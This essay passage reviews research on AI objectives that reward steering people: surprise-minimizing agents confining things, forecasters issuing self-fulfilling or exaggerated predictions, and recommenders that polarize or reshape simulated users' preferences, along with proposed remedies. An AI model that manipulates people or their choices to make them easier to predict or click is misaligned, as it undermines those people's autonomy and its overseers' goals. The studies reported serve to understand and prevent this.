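### Goats, pets and living things

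To explain their objective, Rhinehart and colleagues drew an agent outdoors with some trees and a goat. When the goat wanders out of view, the agent becomes unsure where the goat is. To gain lasting certainty, the agent finds the goat and then builds a fence around it. This illustration describes quite well what the trained agent did to particles in the experiments.

The paper ends with a warning about the same behaviour. If people deployed such agents without safeguards among living things, "the agent may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimated that cooperating would be a better way to avoid future uncertainty. Several robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Rhinehart and colleagues offer these as predictions, and their tests involved no living things. The exception for cooperation might well apply to people, who can take down a fence and can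 also tell the agent when they will be home. But it protects them only while cooperation gives the agent more certainty than confinement would, and a sick or very young person may be easy to confine and have little information to offer.

An agent that seeks variety instead of predictability can have a reason to give others more freedom. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), a comparison of such objectives, describes a principle under which agents try to occupy as many paths of actions and states as they can, and treat reward as a means to keep exploring. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) simulates an agent and a pet in a small arena, with a fence that blocks only the pet and a lever that lets the agent open or close it. One setting controls how much the agent values variety in its own actions and how much it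 values variety in the state of the arena, which includes the pet's position. If only its own actions count, the pet's freedom has no value to the agent. If the state counts too, a roaming pet adds variety, but the agent would value the pet's wandering even if the pet preferred to lie down.

### Steadier consumption in a simulated office

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a task that involves people's habits. An agent sets electricity prices for office workers to encourage them to use power when it is cheap. In each step, which represents one day, the agent receives the grid's prices and sets its own, and the workers shift their consumption in response. The workers were simulated by a program that determined how they reacted to prices.

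The agent's main reward rises as the cost of the energy falls. Arnold and colleagues added Berseth and colleagues' familiarity reward with a weight α:

r = r(energy cost) + α · log p(consumption)

Here p is a bell curve for each hour of the day, fitted to the consumption the agent has seen. The second term penalizes surprise, so the agent does better if the workers' consumption at each hour stays close to its usual level. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this discourages day-to-day changes in people's energy use. They think the workers would benefit too, because the system would be stable rather than erratic.

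With the penalty, the agent settled on a good pricing policy after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without it. Both versions ended with the same energy reward. The penalty also kept the entropy of consumption lower throughout, as measured by variation over the previous 100 steps. The penalty worked best at a weight of about 0.12. At 0.01 it made no real difference, and at 0.25 and above the agent settled on a worse policy than it did with no penalty. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much weight on familiarity hinders exploration.

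Entropy also fell over time without the penalty, because an agent that has found good prices stops changing them much and the workers' responses settle down. Some of the regularity was therefore a by-product of ordinary cost-cutting, but the penalty made entropy fall sooner and further.

The agent also kept consumption consistent from day to day in an odd way, by moving the workers' use into the period just before prices peaked. This saved the building money, but Arnold and colleagues note that such bunching would be bad for the grid if many buildings did it. They attribute the bunching to a cost that their simulation left out, and say that a modified reward could spread consumption more evenly. That is fair, but the agent still gained predictability that nobody had asked for, in a way that was worse for someone else.

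At one step per day in a real office, 50,000 training steps would take 137 years and 110,000 would take about 300. An agent of this kind would have to learn mostly in simulation, so it would start work with a policy fitted to simulated workers. *EcoNet* (2025), a later system for managing household energy, instead uses agents that choose plans by expected free energy with stated preferences, so a household's past consumption becomes a target only if somebody makes it one.

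### Variety is not the same as prediction error

The reward that Berseth and colleagues devised differs a little from prediction error. Their model records how often each state occurs but not the order. Suppose a commuter cycles every other day without fail. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the commuter perfectly, but a model that only counts days will assign even odds each morning, so the surprise will always be 1 bit. The agent could not increase its reward by noticing the pattern, only by avoiding the commuter or changing the commuter's habit, so it has more reason to steer people than a good forecaster has.

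The same applies to the other studies. In Arnold and colleagues' simulation, an office that was quiet every Friday would count as surprising every Friday, because the model uses the same bell curve for a given hour on every day. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent trained only to be certain of the current state does not resist change it can predict, whereas one that minimizes the entropy of visited states tries to prevent any change. In their experiments, only the second aim reliably led agents to stop things. The three studies therefore give good evidence that agents built to minimize variety will reduce it where they can, but weaker evidence about agents that minimize error with a model able to learn patterns over time.

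*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) describes an experiment that selected robots directly for low prediction error. Each robot in a swarm has two small neural networks, one that chooses its actions and one that predicts its next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the pairs that predict best. In the main simulation, 100 robots on a grid sense whether nearby cells are occupied, so most of what a robot has to predict is other robots, all running the same two networks. The robots arranged themselves into structures, though they were not rewarded for doing so, and Kaiser and Hamann got related behaviours from real robots. They had full access to the networks, but they caution that it is hard to tell whether the actions adapted to the predictions or the predictions to the actions.

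### What simulated partners leave out

One premise of the argument is that influencing people is sometimes easier than modelling them. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) built an agent on that idea in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*. A partner who keeps changing strategy is hard to learn about, so their agent earns extra reward when its partner's strategy stays the same between rounds. In a simulated driving task, it was the only agent that learned to avoid all collisions. In another task, a speaker names a goal in a code that changes unless the listener stays nearby. As the listener, the agent learned to make a detour past the speaker to keep the code fixed, and it did better than an agent that could see the speaker's current code.

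These results show that steering can be easier than learning to predict, but the programmers made it easy. Wang and colleagues' partners followed fixed rules, such as holding still whenever the agent finished a round outside a circle. A single tag stops a particle forever, and Arnold and colleagues' workers are programmed to shift their consumption when prices are high. Because the designer of a toy world decides how hard steering is, results from such worlds can't settle whether it would be easier to keep a resident at home or to learn when they go out.

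Simple worlds can also make an agent's behaviour look more purposeful than it is. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes testing agents in a world of predators and prey, where they must find food to keep up their energy. Because an agent may follow its prey for reasons unrelated to energy, the paper also proposes comparisons to rule this out. Researchers would need similar comparisons to tell why a surprise minimizer stays close to a person.

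Real people can also learn to resist a robot's influence. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) compared several robots that tried to influence how human participants drove. With experience, participants found ways to avoid or reduce the influence of two of them. The robot built on the paper's own method kept its influence over repeated interactions, and the paper links lasting influence to people's difficulty in anticipating what the robot would do. An assistant that warmed the living room at seven every evening might soon lose its influence over the resident unless it kept changing its methods.

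## Performative prediction and forecasts that cause their own outcomes

The agents in those experiments could change their surroundings directly, by tagging a particle or setting a price. A forecaster that only publishes numbers can also change outcomes, because people act on forecasts. Researchers call this effect performativity. The forecaster can then reduce its error by announcing whatever makes people easiest to predict. This argument applies to any predictor whose output affects its target, and it doesn't depend on free energy or prior preferences.

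*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) lists several documented cases. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which changes the borrower's finances. The price estimates that the property site Zillow publishes affect what houses sell for. High expectations also tend to improve performance in schools and sport.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. The first predicts which patients will die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. The second predicts which discharged patients will soon be back in hospital. A high score triggers follow-up care, which may keep the patient well and make the prediction false. A hospital that judged both models only by their accuracy would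 rate the first higher for deaths it helped cause and the second lower for readmissions it helped prevent.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that at least one possible forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

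A graph shows why at least one published forecast must come true if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting outcome, both from 0 to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve showing how people respond starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. An unbroken curve between those two points must touch the diagonal.

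Suppose a candidate would win 40% of the vote if the published forecast were zero, and would gain 0.3 points for every point added to the forecast. A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because the candidate would then win 55%. A forecast of 57.1% would produce a result of 57.1%, which makes it what mathematicians call a fixed point.

Continuity often fails in practice because institutions use cutoffs. A school may give extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can cause a jump in the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 otherwise, so no single forecast equals the outcome it causes.

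There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. If the paper announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

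Announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would be equally honest, since each forecast would come true. The choice among them matters a good deal to depositors, but the 1954 theorem guarantees only that an honest forecast exists here and doesn't determine which one the newspaper will print.

### Stability, optimality and steering

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution of data, D(θ), that results from deploying that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from a distribution D, and the performative risk is its average loss on the data it causes:

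PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

If the loss is −log p, the performative risk is simply the forecaster's expected surprise once people have reacted.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it causes, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it causes. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% are all stable. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data give the model's owner no reason to doubt it even when another model would have a lower performative risk.

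They also split performative risk in two. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) measures how well the replacement fits present conditions, and reducing it is learning. Steering means reducing the bracketed term, which measures how much changing those conditions improves or worsens the replacement's fit.

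Suppose the newspaper has been announcing 60% and considers announcing 97%. If runs still happened 60% of the time, a forecast of 97% would have an expected loss of 1.42 nats, compared with the current 0.67. But announcing 97% raises the true probability to 94%, which lowers the expected loss by 1.17 nats, to 0.25. An engineer who tested the new forecast on old records would reject it, because those records don't include the effect of publishing it.

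### Why the training procedure matters

The usual way to deal with a changing world is to retrain the model on recent data, deploy it and repeat. Each round fits the new model to data that resulted from deploying the previous one, and ignores the effect the new model will have on future data. Retraining therefore minimizes only the learning term.

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that this settles on a single stable point if

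ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the model's parameters, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is how strongly a change in the data can shift the slope of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast judged by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. In the election example it moves by 0.3, so a pollster who started 10 points from the stable point would be 3 points from it after one round and 0.9 after two.

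The bank breaks this condition, since it has three stable points, and where retraining ends up depends on where it starts. From an initial forecast of 50%, it goes to 48%, then 45%, and reaches about 10% after a dozen rounds. From 70% it climbs to 90%. The forecaster that directly minimizes its expected loss behaves differently:

| How the newspaper's AI chooses its forecast | Announced | True probability of a run | Expected loss (nats) |
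|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, starting at 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Retraining, starting at 70% | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Directly minimizing performative risk | 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

Direct optimization picks the run wherever it starts, and exaggerates it slightly. Retraining never compares one stable point with another, so it does not favor the world that is easiest to predict, but it can still reach that world, as it does in this example from either starting point. Whether a forecasting system will push people towards regularity therefore depends on how people respond to forecasts as well as how the system learns.

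When the influence is stronger than the condition allows, retraining can run away. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a video platform that displays a video more prominently the longer it expects people to watch. Say the average watch time is a number of minutes reflecting the video's quality plus 1.5 times the prediction. Predictions then grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions prevents this. With a penalty of equal weight to the squared error, the update is

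new prediction = (quality + 1.5 × old prediction) / 2

A video whose quality is worth two minutes settles at a prediction of 4 minutes, and one worth four minutes settles at 8. Retraining therefore keeps the videos in order of quality, even though the platform's own influence is larger than that of quality. This is a hopeful result, but the predictions are inaccurate, since people watch the first video for 8 minutes when the prediction is 4. The result also assumes that the platform's influence is the same for every video, and the order can change if its display matters more for some than for others.

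*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable point is PPAD-hard once the influence of predictions on outcomes even slightly exceeds the retraining condition. This makes it at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They show that any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, produces a stable mixture however people respond. In their example with the jump at one half, plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is always wrong. Gradient descent with small steps instead stays close to one half, and the outcomes split about evenly between 0 and 1.

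### How a system comes to optimize its own influence

To minimize performative risk directly, a forecaster has to find out how people would respond to forecasts it has not published. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why this is usually much harder than finding a stable point. You can check that a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it causes, but to check that it is optimal you would have to know how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would cause. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most work in the field has aimed at stability, and optimality needs much stricter conditions.

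That offers some comfort, but the difficulty is mathematical, and a rough attempt may be enough to affect people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods for deploying slightly altered models, measuring the loss of each after deployment, and adjusting the model in the direction that lowered it. A company that tries several models on live users and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors is doing a crude version of this, whether or not anyone there intends to steer users.

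A forecaster could also learn from records how its forecasts affect outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues train a second model to predict the outcome, using the original forecast as one of its inputs. If the original forecast is a fixed function of a person's details, the second model generally can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of those details. It can if, for instance, the forecasts contain some randomness. The researchers recommend that organisations record their forecasts so that they can anticipate how a new model would affect people before deploying it. This is good advice for a hospital, but the same records would also help a system choose its forecasts for their effects.

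### Scores that reward extreme forecasts

Forecasters are often paid or trained with a proper scoring rule, under which an expert who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting their true belief. The standard example is the logarithmic score, which is surprise with its sign reversed. Oesterheld and colleagues asked what happens when the report does affect the outcome.

Suppose a travel app tells a commuter how likely they are to take the bus rather than cycle, and a forecast of either 50% or 95% would come true once announced. Either forecast would match the true probability, so the expected surprise would equal the entropy of the commuter's choice, which is 0.69 nats at 50% and 0.20 nats at 95%. An app that optimizes its expected logarithmic score will therefore announce 95%, and the commuter will cycle on one day in twenty instead of one in two.

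This holds for any proper score, not just the logarithmic one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the expected score of an honest forecast is always a convex function of the probability, so it is highest at one end of the available range. With two possible outcomes, the best honest forecast is therefore always the highest or lowest one that would come true.

The best-scoring forecast also usually won't be honest. Even if people dampen the forecast's influence and only one forecast would come true, a forecaster can score better by announcing a different one. Suppose the honest forecast is a 70% chance that the commuter takes the bus, and each extra point in the forecast raises that chance by half a point. Under squared error, the app minimizes its expected error by announcing 100%. The commuter then takes the bus on 85% of days. The app's expected error falls from 0.21 to 0.15, but its forecast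 is 15 points too high and the commuter cycles half as often.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of randomly chosen response functions, the optimal forecast almost never comes exactly true, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, and found that the best-scoring forecast was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These toy worlds assume linear responses and an expert who knows exactly how people will react, so the figure is at most a rough guide to the size of the problem.

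Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. With two outcomes, the designer can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but the stakes then have to vary exponentially across the range of probabilities. An expert might earn millions for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that secured honesty would still favour some honest forecasts over others. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a better approach, which is to change the training procedure. If training holds the outcome distribution fixed while it adjusts the forecast, as retraining does, the forecaster gains nothing by choosing among fixed points.

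### Calibrated forecasts of a coin toss

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster's self-fulfilling predictions can be accurate without making people more predictable.

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve this efficiently, however people respond to its forecasts, as long as it can randomize. One such method records its past errors and searches for a forecast around which they cancel. The 1954 theorem showed only that a correct forecast exists, without giving a way to find it.

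Calibration can be worthless. In Perdomo's construction, forecasts concern one yes-or-no outcome, and nothing distinguishes one case from another. If the announced probability p is at most 50%, the true probability is p plus one point, and if p is above 50%, it is p minus one point. No single forecast matches the true probability, which is always one point away, either closer to 50% or just past it.

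Suppose the forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between announcing 50% and announcing slightly more than 50%. The event happens 51% of the time after the lower announcement and just over 49% of the time after the higher one, so the errors cancel. The forecasts pass every calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, though a test that checked the two announcements separately would find the one-point errors. But the outcome is close to a fair coin toss and the forecast is always about 50%, so the expected squared error is about 0.25. This is as large as the variance of the outcome, so the forecasts explain none of that variance.

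If the forecaster had announced 0% instead, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01. Announcing 100% would have given the same error. The calibrated forecast here leaves people as unpredictable as they could be, and its average squared error is 25 times as large.

Ordinary retraining has the same effect. A forecast of 30% leads to an observed rate of 31%, which becomes the next forecast and leads to a rate of 32%. After twenty rounds the forecast reaches 50% and begins to alternate between 50% and 51%. The entropy of the outcome has then risen from 0.89 bits to 1. So retraining a model on outcomes that its own forecasts influence can make people less predictable if they tend to move towards the middle, or more predictable if they tend to move towards the extremes.

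Perdomo regards the result as a criticism of calibration, and argues that a good predictor needs to steer the data here. That is right if the standard is squared error. If the outcome is whether a patient recovers, steering it may also be the whole purpose of the forecast. But squared error is equally low whether everyone recovers or nobody does, and if the outcome is how someone spends the evening, reducing the forecaster's large error would mean taking away that person's freedom to decide. The construction shows that accurate self-fulfilling forecasts need not make the world more regular. It gives no protection against a forecaster that minimizes its error, which would announce 0% or 100% on the first day.

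### How far a forecaster can steer

Morgenstern already saw that a monopoly forecast would have more influence than one of several competing forecasts. *Performative Power* (2022) turns this into a measurable quantity. Take a firm, its users and a set of changes it could make to its algorithm. For each change, work out how far each user's data would move on average compared with no change. The firm's performative power is the largest such average:

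P = max over changes f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where z(u) is the user's data as things stand and z_f(u) is what they would be after change f.

Under suitable conditions, P limits how much a firm can gain by steering people's behaviour. If P is zero, the firm can only learn that behaviour as it is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a small trader who has to accept the market price. In a simple economic model, P is highest for a monopoly, rises with personalized predictions and falls when people have outside options. Two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to bring P to zero, but few real services are. For example, a resident who has taught one household assistant their routine can't easily switch to another.

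Investigators can estimate a lower bound on P by experiment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a price-comparison site that depends on Google for visitors. Experiments found that consistently moving the top search result down could reduce its clicks by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assume the effect is one fifth smaller for the second result, and to be cautious they use the smaller figure for both positions. If 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two places, Google can influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30%, of the site's search traffic. Several of these inputs are assumptions, so the example only illustrates the method.

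Performative power measures how much a firm could change people's behavior, but not in which direction. A firm that could make its users' habits more varied would score as highly as one that could make them all alike. It is still the right measure for testing whether an agent can influence what people do. That influence was built into the toy worlds of the surprise-minimizing agents.

People can also influence a forecaster's predictions. Fybish and Susnjak note that a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra care may exaggerate their symptoms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a group can plant a signal in its data, such as a hidden mark in uploaded videos, and teach the platform's model to associate it with a label the group wants. If 1% of users take part and the signal otherwise occurs once in 10,000 cases, an idealized learner will give data with the signal the desired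 label at least 99% of the time. A small group that understands how a forecaster learns may therefore be able to change its predictions.

### Designing forecasters that don't choose the outcome

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building systems that answer questions and pursue no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system. It warns that an AI maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable, and that even a purely predictive system could end up choosing among self-fulfilling prophecies.

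One response is to make the choice openly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that treats a published forecast as an intervention and looks for forecasts that are consistent with their own effects. If there are several, a separate component selects one using explicit criteria that people can audit. For the bank, the criteria could favour the 10% forecast, which makes a run least likely. The forecast would still influence depositors, but in a direction that a person had chosen.

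Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, in which the forecaster predicts what would happen under each possible action and the person in charge then decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which the forecaster manipulates this decision towards problems with lower entropy, because they are easier to score well on. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest in which each forecaster earns its own score minus its rival's. Making the world easier to predict then raises both scores equally and leaves the rewards unchanged. This removes the incentive to steer, but it requires rivals of similar ability that don't collude.

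*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) accepts that people consult a forecaster because they want its answers to influence them, and tries to remove only the forecaster's choice, by having its system report a set of values instead of picking one. For the bank, a set that covered 10%, 60% and 90% would give the newspaper's AI no way to favour a run, but a depositor deciding whether to withdraw their savings would learn very little from it.

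## Incentives to change what users want

A forecast can change what people do without changing what they want. For example, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run can lead depositors to withdraw money they would rather leave in the bank. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and articles people see, may have an incentive to change the wants themselves. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the way for a social media algorithm to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just show people what they already like. His reason is that it is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm would make users more extreme.

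### Predictable, satisfied and extreme users

Russell's claim combines three changes that can happen separately. Suppose a recommender shows 100 items to each of four people and can predict how often each person will click, but not which items they will click on.

| User | Clicks | Surprise per item (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate who clicks on half of everything | 50 | 1.00 |
| Moderate who has lost interest | 5 | 0.29 |
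| Moderate who enjoys nearly everything | 95 | 0.29 |
| Choosy extremist | 30 | 0.88 |

A bored user and a contented user are equally predictable, and both are easier to predict than an extremist. A system scored on the accuracy of its predictions would do equally well with a bored user or a contented one, but a system scored on clicks would do well only with the contented one.

Predictability still helps a system that maximizes clicks, because it has to choose what to show. If someone wants to read about a random one of ten topics each day, a recommender that can show only one article will pick the right topic a tenth of the time, but it can be right every day if the person always wants the same topic. Preferences can also be easy to satisfy for other reasons. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that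 there may be more content for some tastes, and that strong preferences may produce more engagement than neutral ones.

The claim that extremists are more predictable than moderates is empirical. If moderates turned out to be more predictable, the same incentive would push users towards moderation.

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. People are hard to change, so any gain from changing them would probably be small compared with the gain from showing them something they already want to click on. Introducing somebody to a new channel might also make their clicks more predictable by changing what they know about, without changing their preferences.

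A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that extreme content gets clicks straight away. An algorithm that showed it for that reason might still radicalize people, but only as a side effect. A feed can even fill with content that people dislike if the algorithm misinterprets their reactions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's algorithm treats outrage as interest. As a test, the commenter suggested training the algorithm in a world where extreme content doesn't make people more predictable, and checking whether it recommends such content less often.

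### When a learner discovers that it can change its users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the general problem of auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A news service can cause such a shift by changing who its readers are, for example by driving away those who are hard to predict, or by changing what each reader is interested in. These shifts can be good. For example, a collision warning changes the data when it makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted crash, as it is meant to.

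Whether a system will exploit such a shift depends on how it learns as well as on how it is scored. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish three conditions:

- An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

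If some of the news service's readers are harder to predict than the rest, there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive may be hidden from a recommender that learns only from whether each reader clicked, because it gets no information about how its choices affect who comes back. Comparing several recommenders after a month can reveal the incentive, since one that has lost its hard-to-predict readers will look more accurate. Even then, the system may not act on the incentive, perhaps because it can't identify which articles drive people away.

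Krueger and colleagues built a simple forecasting test to find out which kinds of training reveal such incentives. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero, and its loss is the squared error. Forecasting zero for both minimizes its expected loss in that round. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

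Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Forecasting zero for both then gives an average total error of 2 per round. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but eliminates the error on the first number from the next round onwards, so the average total falls to about 1.25. The learner reduces its total error by forecasting the second number less accurately, because that forecast makes the first number perfectly predictable.

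Ordinary training almost never led to this strategy, because such training adjusts the forecast to reduce the error in the current round, and a forecast above 0.5 always increases that error.

Population-based training often produced learners that exploited the shift, even though the loss function was unchanged. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. If one learner's forecast for the second number drifts above 0.5 by chance, its first number stops varying, its error falls, and the method copies it. The learners exploited the shift more often when the population was larger, which made chance outliers more likely, and when the intervals between replacements were shorter, which gave the method more chances to select them. Companies that choose between models by testing them on live users select in much the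 same way.

A second test showed that designing a system to be short-sighted may not be enough to prevent this. An agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again made agents cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation in 10 of 30 runs without any population, although this required particular starting conditions. A Q-learning agent usually repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it has often cooperated in the previous round too and receives the reward for that. It can then learn to value cooperating without planning ahead.

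### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a reader would click on. Whenever it showed a reader an article at the top of the page, readers of that type became more interested in the article's topic. They also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. Readers' interests and the mix of reader types therefore changed whatever the training method, and after a few hundred steps the service typically had only one type of reader left.

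Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The change in interests could have been a side effect of better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change in both the readership and readers' interests than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and with less change when it was below 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders could make use of the incentive. The pattern held for other settings of the simulation as long as the readership started evenly mixed and changed faster than readers' interests did.

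They also proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. In the forecasting test, a learner that makes the wrong forecast moves to another copy before the next round, so a different learner gets the benefit. For household assistants, the equivalent would be sending each one to a different flat every evening. An assistant that talked a resident out of walking would make predictions easier only for its successor.

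Swapping brought behaviour in both simple tests close to that of ordinary training, though with ten learners and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it made little difference to the shift under population-based training and made learning harder under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become different over time. Once two services have different readers, a recommender that suits one may be wrong for the other. Real households differ from the start, so an assistant rotated among them would also be much less useful to any particular resident.

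### Polarizing simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues' recommender learned to predict clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied one that learned to maximize clicks over time, which is closer to Russell's case. This Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing an article from the opposing side raised the probability that a partisan reader would click on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of polarization on social media.

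The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first showed left-wing readers left-wing and centrist articles to test what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. For roughly the second half of the session, it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, what they already liked.

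Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have taught it to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The commenter on zdgroff's post proposed a similar test. The simpler explanation does not fit the simulation, because the recommender showed articles that were unlikely to get clicks and gained from them only later.

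Training repeatedly arrived at the polarizing strategy, even though a simple alternative got a similar number of clicks. The alternative recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source.

The strategy made readers easier to satisfy but not always easier to predict. One moderate reader began with a 30% chance of clicking on an article from their own side, which corresponds to 0.88 bits of surprise. If polarization raised that chance to 50%, the reader would click more often but be harder to predict, with 1 bit of surprise. At the 75% maximum, the surprise would be 0.81 bits, only slightly lower than at the start.

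### Penalizing unsafe shifts

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they held some preferences than when they held others. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a dial, starting near 130°. At every step, users chose an item from a selection and then adjusted their preferences, partly towards what they expected to enjoy in future selections. A setting called β controlled how closely their choices followed their preferences. It varied around the dial, with one peak of 1 and another of 4.

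Suppose a recommender's selection contains two equally common items, one that fits the user's preferences perfectly and one that the user feels neutral about. Under Carroll and colleagues' choice rule, the user picks the better item with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). This is 73% when β is 1 and 98% when β is 4, so engagement rises with the same selection, while the entropy of the user's choice falls from 0.84 bits to 0.13. In this example, users who become more predictable also become easier to satisfy, as Russell assumed.

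A recommender trained to maximize engagement over the whole interaction pushed users' preferences towards a single point. One trained to maximize engagement only at the current step did the same, but to a lesser degree. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), lists making users more predictable as an example of manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues propose specifying some "safe shifts" and penalizing departures from them. They used two reference points, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. For each item the user chooses, the penalized recommender adds three scores, which measure how well the item suits the user's present, initial and natural preferences. Making a user enjoy something they would otherwise have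 disliked then raises the first score but lowers the other two.

| Recommender | Present preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
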